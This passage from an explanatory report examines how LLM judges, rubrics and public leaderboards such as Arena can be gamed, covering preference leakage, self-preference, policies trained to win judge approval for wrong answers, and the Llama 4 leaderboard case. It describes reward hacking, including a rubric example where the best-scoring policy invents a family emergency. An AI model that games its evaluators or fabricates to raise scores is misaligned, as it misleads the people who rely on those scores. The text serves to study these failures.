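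Some disagreement between annotators is noise. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which examines hate speech labels, acknowledges that a two-to-one split may mean only that one annotator misread the post. Its evidence comes from one dataset and one family of classifiers, so it only hypothesizes that reward models lose minority judgements in the same way.

Even a representative group of annotators can choose only among the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among answers written to express different values, then compared their choices with the answers of 21 language models. The models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences, because nearly all of them leaned towards secular values and personal autonomy. An LLM judge classified the models' answers and was 80% to 91%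 accurate on answers whose values the researchers knew.

When the researchers drew four answers from one model, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model to write four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. Common training methods could not teach a policy to favour traditional values when they used PRISM's original answers, even though those came from 21 models, but they did much better with the more varied sets. Comparisons between finished models can also lack the answer an annotator wants. If both models give the grieving user a secular reply, an annotator who wanted a religious one still has to vote for one of them, and the developer records that vote as a preference.

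## Language models and rubrics used for both training and testing

Developers can avoid much of the cost of human annotators by using a strong language model instead. The model may write answers for a smaller model to imitate, or compare the smaller model's answers to produce preference data. An LLM judge then grades the trained model. Because developers want the best available model for each job, they often use the same model, or a closely related one, to produce the training data and to judge the result.

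Suppose the strong model writes emails in short paragraphs with a cheerful closing line. A student model trained on its output will write them that way too. If the strong model then grades the student, it may score this style higher whether or not readers like it. This is called preference leakage, the inflation of scores because the judge is related to the model that produced the training data.

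### Measuring preference leakage

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a judge can be related to the model that generated the training data. They can be the same model. One can be a fine-tuned version of the other or have been trained on its answers. Or they can belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

To measure the effect, the researchers took 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection, and had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 3.3 70B each answer them. They fine-tuned separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. They started from versions without instruction training because that training might already have included other models' answers. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the fine-tuned models against one another on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval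 2.0.

The leakage score compares two students and the two judges related to them. For each student, the researchers calculate

excess = (win rate from related judge − average win rate from both judges) / average win rate from both judges

The score is the mean of the two students' excesses. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. The average is 50%, and 60% is 20% above that, so the excess for GPT-4o's student is 20%. Gemini's student likewise gets 60% from Gemini and 40% from GPT-4o, so the leakage score is also 20%. If both judges gave GPT-4o's student 70%, the score would be zero, because a difference in quality that appears equally in both judges' ratings doesn't count as leakage.

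The table gives the scores averaged over the two benchmarks.

| Generators, also used as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| LLaMA 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

If both judges favoured their own students equally, a score of 23.6% would mean that a student had a win rate of about 62% with its related judge and 38% with the other, so a developer could turn a clear loss into a clear win by changing the judge.

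The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and LLaMA may mean that neither judge favours its own student, or that both judges prefer the same style and overrate both students equally. The score cannot distinguish these cases because it measures only disagreement between judges. Both high-scoring pairs include Gemini, so Gemini may simply have had different preferences from the other two.

The leakage score also can't show which judge is wrong, because it uses no human verdicts. Li and colleagues addressed this with pairs of answers that people had already compared. One answer in each pair came from a model related to GPT-4 through its training data, such as Vicuna. They calculated how often GPT-4 chose the related model's answer when people preferred the other one, and subtracted how often it made the opposite mistake. The difference was 17.8 points, so GPT-4 favoured related models relative to human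 preferences.

Most of the remedies they tried on these pairs failed. The difference was 18.3 points with a changed prompt, 18.7 with paraphrased answers and 20.7 with one method of automatic calibration. Having the judge reason step by step lowered it slightly, to 15.6. Only contextual calibration, which corrects the judge's output using a held-out set of examples, lowered it substantially, to 7.3.

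### How the relationship and the training method change the effect

Leakage was strongest when the judge was closely related to the model that generated the students' training data. With Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, the leakage score was 23.6% when the generators judged their own students, and 19% to 22% when the generator was a model the researchers had trained on the judge's answers. It fell to 8.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges, and to 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The older judges are also weaker, so their verdicts may have been too noisy to show a consistent preference.

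The researchers also mixed one generator's answers with human-written answers or answers from many other models. Leakage rose with the generator's share of the data, and they found no share below which it disappeared. The smallest student models tended to have the highest leakage scores. Li and colleagues suggest that small models learn mostly the features that recur throughout the data, such as formatting.

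Their most relevant result for human-feedback training comes from an experiment with direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the strong model chose between pairs of answers to the same prompt, as an annotator would, but did not write the training answers. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when students imitated the strong model's answers. When the researchers only put four of the strong model's answers in the student's prompt, the score was −2.7%.

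Replacing annotators with a related model caused much less leakage than copying its answers, at least for one student model and one pair of judges. The researchers did not test reinforcement learning against the judge's scores, which could make the policy exploit the judge's preferences more.

Style explains part of the leakage. The judges did about as well as guessing when asked to identify their own students' answers, but a small classifier correctly identified which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time. The students' answers therefore had consistent features that the judges could respond to without recognizing the source. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for LLaMA and Gemini. Leakage was also greater for writing and programming than for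 mathematics, where judging depends less on taste.

There is little evidence of how much this distorts public rankings. Li and colleagues found that AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the judge, ranked three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than human voters did, but three models are too few to establish the size of the effect.

### A judge's preference for its own answers

A judge may also favour text it wrote, which researchers call self-preference. A benchmark can avoid this by never letting a model grade its own answers, but that rule does not prevent preference leakage, because the student is a different model from the judge.

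*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines self-preference as a model rating its own text above text that people consider equally good. Models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. Leakage seems to work differently, since the judges in Li and colleagues' experiment could barely recognise their student models' answers.

A judge that often picks its own answers isn't necessarily biased. As *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out, a model that always beats a much weaker rival should always choose itself. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates justified preference from bias by using tasks with checkable answers. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, but much of this preference was correct. They were most likely to favour their own wrong answers on tasks they performed poorly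 on, and reasoning at length before the verdict made this less likely.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to keep differences in quality from affecting their measure of self-preference on open-ended answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers by 20 other models to 100 prompts, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with others rated equal, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers measured how often a model picked its own answer in both orders, then subtracted the rate at which it picked a designated answer when neither was its own.

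Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%, so it favoured other models' answers. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' and three showed no reliable preference. A developer therefore cannot correct for self-preference by subtracting the same amount from every model's grade of its own answers.

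These figures depend on the two judges that decided which answers were equal. If both undervalue something that LongCat does well, LongCat's correct choices will look like bias. In a test of deliberately difficult cases, human experts agreed with the classification of pairs as equal or unequal 79.8% of the time.

### Similar mistakes across companies

Choosing a judge from another company avoids the most direct relationships between judge and policy, but the two may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even models with nothing in common might agree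 more than 33% of the time. But models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

When a model graded other models against its own answers, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it approved wrong answers that it would have given too. It understated the accuracy of better models because it rejected correct answers that it had missed.

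Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would produce by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, they are both right 64% of the time and pick the same wrong option another 1.3% of the time, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree 76% of the time, their similarity is 0.31. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give to every option, so it also counts near-agreement.

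Nine models judged the free-text answers that 39 models gave to 8,707 questions, without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models that were more similar to it, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B marked Qwen 2.5 7B's answers correct 71% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B's 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama 3.1 70B was more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, scoring 51% against 41%.

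In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different developers. This is worrying for anyone who expects a variety of strong judges to cancel out one another's errors. However, the findings are correlations from questions of knowledge and reasoning, so they do not show that judges from different companies prefer the same styles.

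Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, ranked 15 models twice, once by how well their open-ended answers did with GPT-4o as the judge and once by how closely their own verdicts as judges matched GPT-4o's. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97 on Arena-Hard and 0.84 on AlpacaEval. These figures exclude more than half of the comparisons because GPT-4o changed its verdict when the answers switched places.

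Models that judge like GPT-4o tend to write answers that GPT-4o prefers. They may share its preferences, or they may be more capable in general. General ability probably explains much of the pattern, because a benchmark that combined models' agreement with GPT-4o's judgments and a test scored by a program ranked models nearly the same way as Chatbot Arena's human voters, with a correlation of 0.94.

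### When the system contains a judge

In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz (2026) argues that even a varied set of judges stops being independent once developers build judges into the systems they test. Her examples are search systems that find documents and write answers from them. Researchers first compare an LLM judge's ratings with people's on existing systems and find good agreement. Developers then use similar judges inside their systems, for example to reorder the retrieved documents, and this improves the results by human standards. But the new systems produce whatever the judge rates highly, and nobody has checked whether the judge still agrees with people about these systems.

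Dietz compares this with defining relevance as the top 20 results of BM25, an old keyword-search method, which would give BM25 a perfect score. In a post about the paper, *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, she adds that judges from different families still share training text. Developers can also train a system against several judges at once, so any safeguard in the evaluator can become part of the system. She recommends checking judges against new human verdicts in every evaluation cycle.

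The paper reports no new experiment, but its argument applies well to human-feedback training. A policy trained against a panel of judges will produce what that panel approves, so the panel can no longer serve as an independent test. Dietz overstates the difference when she claims that developers cannot build human judgement into a system in the same way. Reward models attempt to do this, and policies can learn to win people's approval for wrong answers. Fresh human judgements are still harder to exploit, because training cannot query them thousands of times.

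### Judges without a reference answer

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested whether a mixture of judges would catch a policy that had trained on its own verdicts. Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics questions and judged its own answers without seeing the solutions. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer answers it had approved over those it had rejected. Zhou checked the final answers against the known solutions but did not use this check in training.

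After two rounds of training, the judge approved 94% of the answers to 1,319 test questions, up from 72%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of approved ones, the approval rate hardly changed, so rewarding the judge's approval caused the rise.

The low accuracy was deliberate. Zhou prevented the policy from reasoning at length, because a judge can overstate accuracy only when there are wrong answers to approve:

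overstatement = (1 − accuracy) × false-approval rate − accuracy × false-rejection rate

A lenient judge overstates accuracy most on tasks that the policy usually gets wrong. If the judge approves every correct answer and 90% of the wrong ones, it overstates accuracy by 72 percentage points when 20% of answers are correct, but by only 9 points when 90% are correct. When Zhou let the policies reason, the measured overstatement fell to between 9 and 13 points.

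Judges from other companies also approved more of the wrong answers after training. The false-approval rate of Google's Gemma 3 12B rose from 76% to 92%, and that of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rose from 48% to 57%. Even when Qwen, Llama and Gemma all had to approve an answer, 55% of the wrong ones passed.

Training against this three-judge panel raised the panel's false-approval rate from 41% to 73% on a smaller set of questions. A larger Qwen model not used in training also approved many more wrong answers. This is what we would expect from Dietz's argument. However, when Zhou repeated the original experiment with Gemma as both policy and judge, approval rose without a gain in accuracy in only three of five runs.

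The most effective defence was to make the judge write down its own final answer before comparing it with the policy's. Zhou initially told the judge only to recompute the solution, and it still approved 71.9% of the wrong answers. Making it write down its answer first cut the false-approval rate to 1.2% on the same 128-question check. The judge could see the policy's answer both times, so hiding it wasn't necessary.

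A judge that solves each problem without seeing the policy's answer approves a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of these problems when it could reason, so its false-approval rate should be at most 7%. Zhou also trained policies with such a judge, and it approved none of about 380 wrong answers. This reward prevented false progress, but the policies did not become more accurate.

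### The judge's own errors

Two months later, Gozel (2026) replied in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* that the defence fails when the judge can't solve the task. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, and so has a business interest in finding faults with them. Gozel published the test suites and the record of every candidate with the paper, so others can check the results.

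Gozel first examined the standard judge settings in eight popular evaluation tools. None of the 24 relevant settings made the judge commit to its own solution before seeing the answer. Nine included instructions to work through the problem with the answer already visible, the approach that had failed in Zhou's experiment.

In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote small Python programs in batches of eight, and the two best-scoring programs guided the next batch. Half of a program's score came from tests that the search could use and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel ran hidden tests to check which programs were correct. The table shows how many of the 96 programs in each run scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests.

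| Task | Ordinary judging, two runs | Commit-first judging, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

Two other tasks were so easy for Sonnet that there were no errors for the search to exploit.

On the interval task, the ordinary judge found the faulty line, described what it did and gave it as a reason for a perfect score. Having Opus commit to its own program first solved this problem because that program happened to be correct. On the duration task, Opus committed to a program that accepted badly formed input. In one run, the final programs passed 66.7% of the hidden checks, the same as Opus's own program, but their average score was 0.99. In the other run, the pass rate recovered to 95.8%.

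Gozel proposes a precaution that takes little work, which is to have the judge solve the tasks beforehand and check its answers. Opus failed the duration task in all three attempts, which correctly suggested trouble. But it solved the interval task only once in three attempts, so the success there may have been partly luck. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, solved the interval task all three times, and even with ordinary judging only 4 of its 96 programs got high scores while failing the hidden tests. The judge and the program writer were both Claude models, so a shared misunderstanding may have contributed to the original failure.

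The two papers disagree less than Gozel's title suggests. Zhou's limit on false approvals already depends on how often the judge is wrong. Zhou also found that committing first made a very small judge worse at selecting programs but helped a larger one. Gozel's experiment shows that even a strong judge can be wrong about a particular simple task, and that selection can then reproduce its mistake. The method needs an answer or program that the judge can compare with its own, so it would not work for the student's email about a late assignment, which could have many good versions.

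### Rubrics in both roles

A developer can grade open-ended answers against a fixed rubric instead of a single correct answer. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test how well models answer health questions. That year, Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics as rewards for training.

A rubric replaces one broad judgement with several narrower ones, and people can read the criteria and object to them. There is some evidence that splitting the judgement reduces bias. Yang and colleagues had strongly biased judges compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority verdict. This reduced the measured self-preference by 31.5% on average.

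But a rubric gives no credit or penalty for anything its writers left out. Suppose the rubric for the student's email gives 2 points for acknowledging the delay, 3 for giving a reason and 5 for naming a new deadline. An honest email without a reason gets 7 points, while one that invents a family emergency gets all 10. If the starting model writes both equally often and β is 1, the best possible policy invents the emergency 95% of the time. This raises the score on a test with the same rubric, and testing on new prompts doesn't reveal the problem if their rubrics also ignore honesty.

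Rubrics that only add points can also encourage long answers, since each extra sentence may satisfy another criterion and cannot lower the score. A developer can subtract points for padding or false statements, but only if someone has foreseen the fault and written a criterion for it.

Judges can also introduce errors by misinterpreting the criteria. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma judges tended to overrate Gemma models on HealthBench. The effect was especially strong for Gemma-4B, which overrated its own answers by nearly 11 points, while Llama judges showed no strong preference for themselves or related models. The bias was comparatively low for criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. In Gozel's experiment, the ordinary judge also misread what the interval task required, even though it had an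 explicit rubric.

A developer who wants to detect both the rubric's omissions and the judge's misreadings has to change both the rubric and the judge between training and testing. Changing only one leaves the other's errors in place.

### Written principles in both roles

Some developers guide training with general principles instead of criteria for each prompt. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares answers according to written principles, and its choices become preference data. A developer can give an LLM judge the same principles when testing the trained model.

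General principles leave more to interpretation than rubrics do. If the model that applies a principle about respect treats apologies as a sign of respect, training will make the student's emails more apologetic, and a judge that interprets the principle the same way will count this as an improvement.

Using the same principles for training and testing can still be reasonable. A developer who trains a model to follow certain principles needs to know whether it does, which requires a test based on those principles. The test needs a reliable judge, preferably one whose interpretation of the principles people have checked. Even then, the test measures only whether the model follows the principles, not whether they are good. If the principles required caution but not helpfulness, a model that refused to explain how to stop a Linux program would get full marks.

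## Public preference leaderboards as training targets

On a public preference leaderboard, the people who judge a model are independent of its developer and of any company's annotators, judge models and rubrics. The best-known leaderboard is Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. However, developers can collect the prompts that voters write, test many models on the voters, and train towards what voters prefer. If they do, the votes are no longer an outside check on their models.

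### How Arena turns votes into scores

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or for a tie. Arena fits the Bradley–Terry formula to these votes, with one score for each model instead of one for each answer. It reports the scores on the scale used for chess ratings, where a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the comparisons that don't end in a tie, and a model with a 10-point lead about 51%. Beside each score, Arena now gives the range of ranks the model could hold, given the uncertainty in all the scores.

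The formula can rank two models that were never compared directly, as long as other comparisons link them. This works only if voters keep asking for the same kinds of things. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million comparisons and 243 public models from 42 developers in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 of the models to voters, although its list of retired models named only 47. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, withdrawing one model before the mix of tasks changed produced a completely different final ranking.

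### How prompts and votes reach developers

A developer that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt that voters send to that model. Other developers had to rely on public releases or ask for 20% of the data involving their models. Singh and colleagues used each developer's share of the comparisons to estimate its share of the data. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% and OpenAI 20.4%, while the developers of 83 open-weight models had received 29.7% combined. Testing more models also brings in more prompts. Cohere, where eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked, collected 5.9% of the prompts with one model on the site and 19.4% with three.

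Old prompts help a developer prepare for new votes because users submit some of them again. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Arena's users also ask about some subjects more than others. In a released set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mention *Star Trek* and none mention Chaucer.

To see how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same amount of training, changing only the share of training data that came from Arena. They used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning unrelated to Arena.

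| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The researchers conclude that the gains are specific to Arena. The first column of results is strong evidence that Arena data helps on Arena-like prompts, since nobody had tuned the training settings to produce that result. The MMLU results are weaker evidence that the gains stop there. Accuracy fell at 30% and mostly recovered at 70%, so it did not decline steadily as Arena data increased, and a multiple-choice test doesn't measure whether the models also became better at answering open-ended questions from other people. The models may have learned what Arena voters prefer or become better at conversation in general. Distinguishing these explanations would require open-ended prompts from another source and judges with different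 preferences.

The paper discloses that Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard. The study began after the researchers noticed that Arena showed voters one of those models less often than rival models.

### Choosing the best of several variants

A developer can also use Arena without training on its data, by submitting several versions of a model under anonymous names and releasing the one that scores best. Singh and colleagues collected a sample of comparisons from January to March 2025 and found 27 private models from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They identified the developers by asking the models who had made them. Models sometimes get this wrong, so the counts are approximate.

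Picking the highest score gives an inflated result even if the variants are all equally good. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants and each score has a standard error of 10 points, which takes about 1,200 votes per variant in evenly matched comparisons. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score will be about 15 points too high, or about 20 points with 27 variants.

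Real variants usually differ in quality. If their true scores also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten will score about 22 points above the average variant. Only half of that lead is due to luck, so the developer has found a better model, but the score overstates the improvement.

Votes collected after release reduce the error that comes from selecting a lucky variant. If the winner among the ten equally good variants gets another 2,000 votes and Arena pools them with the first 1,200, the expected error falls from 15 points to about 6. A score based on the new votes alone would not have this error. But new votes can't correct for a preference that voters consistently share. If a variant leads because it sounds more certain than it should, it will keep its lead as more votes come in. Choosing among variants is a form of best-of-n with Arena's votes as the reward, and later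 votes on the same site have the same systematic errors.

To test this on the real leaderboard, Cohere submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The reported uncertainty was about 20 points either way. If that is a 95% interval, then on average two identical copies should differ by about 12 points, and the higher score should be about 6 points too high. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

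### Arena's reply

Arena disputed most of the paper's main claims. It objected to the claim that private testing can raise a score by 100 points, because that number came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen how widely the variants differed. The objection is sound. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. If scores are normally distributed, these gains require standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, respectively.

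Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. If the variants are equally good, the calculated gain is about 14 points, so Arena's figure is plausible. A model with an 11-point lead wins less than 52% of the time, but the lead can still move it up several places where scores are close together. Arena added that helping developers find their best model is good. That is true if "best" means best for users, but less so if voters consistently overrate something.

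Arena replied that the identical copies' scores lay within each other's margin of error. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from that error.

Arena also said that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. Singh and colleagues reported that 8.9% of the data went to fully open-source models and counted open-weight models separately; the two categories total 38.6%. Google and OpenAI's shares are large under either way of counting.

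The paper's most quoted number is a 112% relative gain from training on Arena data, from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts judged by a language model, so the result can't show how far a model would rise among human voters. ArenaHard's rankings correlate closely with Arena's, at 98.6% according to the paper, but that correlation comes from existing models and may not hold for a model trained on this kind of prompt.

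Three of Arena's answers concern fairness. First, it said that any developer may test as many variants as Arena's systems can handle, and that large laboratories submit more because they build more. It added that it had helped Cohere with nine unreleased models since January 2025, including vision models. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories, however, and they suspect that only some developers knew about the option. Second, Arena denied having an unstated policy, saying it had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024. But it also promised in the same reply to "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the published rules had not made this clear. Third, Arena said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, which may be the reason, but the practice still gives those models' developers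 more data.

Arena promised to mark retired models clearly. It also said that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, Arena would label the score of the developer's model as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes after release.

The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on April 30, 2026, go further in one respect: they apply the label, now "preliminary", to any model that a developer first tested anonymously. They don't specify how many fresh votes are enough, or whether votes from the private test still count afterwards. Developers may still test several variants, with no stated limit. Arena gives them the results privately and shares conversations from these tests "to help them improve their models". Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version of the rules that also covers tests of AI agents,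 is the same on all these points. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three variants at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal, so an outsider can't calculate how much selection went into a given score.

### Llama 4

The clearest public case of a model built for Arena's voters came with Llama 4. In its launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (April 5, 2025), Meta advertised a score of 1,417, the second highest on the leaderboard, for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick, one of the new models. Meta released a different version of Maverick for download.

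Three days later, Arena released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons. It wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the answers were longer and more heavily formatted than usual, with many emoticons. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when Arena tested it. Neighbouring models often had close scores, so the fall of 30 places makes the gap between the two versions look larger than it was.

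Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed uneven results on services that were still setting up the models. His denial and Arena's statement can both be true, because a developer doesn't need the test prompts to train a model that voters like. Keeping the prompts secret would therefore not have prevented such training. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name.

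Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a harsher account. He told the *Financial Times* that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*.

These statements establish that Meta advertised the score of one model and released another, but not how Meta tuned the experimental version, whether it used Arena's data to do so, or whether that version was among the 27 private models. Under Arena's 2026 rules, a developer that wants a score before a model's public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. The rules still allow a developer to tune a model for voters and then release that same model.

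### What adjusting for style corrects

Arena has tried to separate what an answer says from how it looks. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for style to the formula that produces the scores. With length as the only style feature, it becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + g × z)))

z = (length of A's answer − length of B's answer) / (sum of the two lengths)

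Here s_A and s_B are the models' scores before conversion to the chess scale, and g is the weight of length, estimated from the votes. We can estimate g because the same model writes answers of different lengths. If models tend to win more often when their answers are longer than the opponent's, g will be positive. Dividing by the sum makes a 20-token difference count much more between short answers than between long ones.

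Suppose g is 1.2 and models A and B are equal except that A always writes 600 tokens and B always writes 300. Then z is one third, and A wins 60% of the comparisons. The ordinary method would put A about 70 points ahead. The adjusted method, which estimates g from votes on other models, gives the two the same score.

Li and colleagues also adjusted for headings, bold text and lists, but length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone.

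The adjustment can remove credit that an answer deserves. A model that explains its reasoning will write longer answers and may also be right more often. Since longer answers then win more often, the formula attributes part of the benefit of being right to length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say randomised trials would be needed to measure the effect of style itself.

The adjustment also doesn't remove preferences for features missing from its formula. Voters may favor confident false statements or agreement with their mistaken beliefs, and the adjusted score will still reflect that. With the adjustment on, Llama 4's experimental version dropped only from second place to fifth. Its remaining lead over the downloadable version may have come partly from real quality and partly from features that Arena did not adjust for.

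Adjusting leaderboard scores for length doesn't change the votes, so a reward model fitted to the raw votes will still learn to favour length. If a developer trains towards the adjusted score instead, the policy may exploit another feature, as happened when Lamparth and colleagues penalised length and their policy became more confident and less accurate.

Arena has since used the same technique for other biases. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes an experiment, begun in March 2026, that turned 10% of ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias in May. It could do so because it knew each answer's position and each model's maker, but it has no such record of which answers contain false claims.

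### Paid evaluations and automatic votes

Arena's financial ties to developers have grown since the dispute. In September 2025 it began selling evaluations to model developers and other companies. LMArena's *New Product* offers them detailed analyses of community feedback, samples of the underlying data and guaranteed delivery times, with the stated aim of helping them improve their models. Arena promises to use the same method for every model regardless of commercial interest, and to offer nonprofits flexible pricing. There is no public evidence that payment has changed any model's rank. But even if scoring is neutral, a customer that buys more feedback learns more about what the voters like, and can use that knowledge to train its next model before they judge it.

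Arena's AutoEval, dated July 30, 2026 in its *Product Changelog*, scores new models before people have voted on them. Arena trained a reward model on millions of its users' votes. To evaluate a new model, Arena takes prompts and answers from real comparisons and has the new model answer the same prompts. The reward model scores both answers, and Arena converts the difference between the scores into a probability that the new model wins. It counts that probability as a fractional vote, combines it with the human votes on other models, and calculates scores in the usual way. This takes less than an hour. Arena labels the result "AutoEval" until enough human votes arrive.

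Arena tested AutoEval by training a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and scoring all the models that came out afterwards, which makes the test a fair check of whether old votes can predict new rankings. Arena reports a correlation of more than 0.98 between the resulting ranking and the ranking from live votes. It also reports that, across more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better of two over 90% of the time when they were more than 10 points apart, and every time when they were more than 15 points apart.

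A correlation this high is easier to reach across a whole leaderboard than among one developer's candidates. Suppose the true scores of the models on a leaderboard have a standard deviation of 25 points, and AutoEval's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation between AutoEval's scores and the true scores is then 0.98. If the true scores of one developer's candidates have a standard deviation of only 3 points, the same errors give a correlation of 0.51.

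Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist models from a large pool, but choosing the top scorers would magnify its errors. If the developer in this example scores 100 variants and keeps the top scorer, AutoEval will rate it about 15 points above the average variant, but its true lead will be only about 4 points. Preference Proxy Evaluations also found that a reward model's ability to rank existing chat models barely predicted the quality of the policies trained with it.

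Training could do more damage than selection. As far as is known, no developer had trained the models in Arena's test to score well on AutoEval, so its errors on them didn't come from training that exploited its weaknesses. Training a policy against AutoEval could lead to the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. A developer without access to AutoEval could fit its own reward model to Arena's votes and train against that instead. The two reward models would probably share some mistakes, as did the two that Anthropic fitted to separate halves of its data.

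Live votes would eventually expose mistakes that only the reward models make, such as giving a high score to an answer that people find absurd. But if voters and reward models make the same mistake, the votes will confirm AutoEval's prediction.

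## User ratings as reward and as release test

A company with a popular chatbot can collect feedback from its users, who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, copy an answer, choose between two answers or come back the next day. Developers train on these signals and also use them to decide whether to release a new version. Users have an advantage over paid annotators because they judge answers to their own questions and know what they wanted. But if users like something that is bad for them, both the reward and the release test will favour it.

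### Hearts as reward, forecast and result

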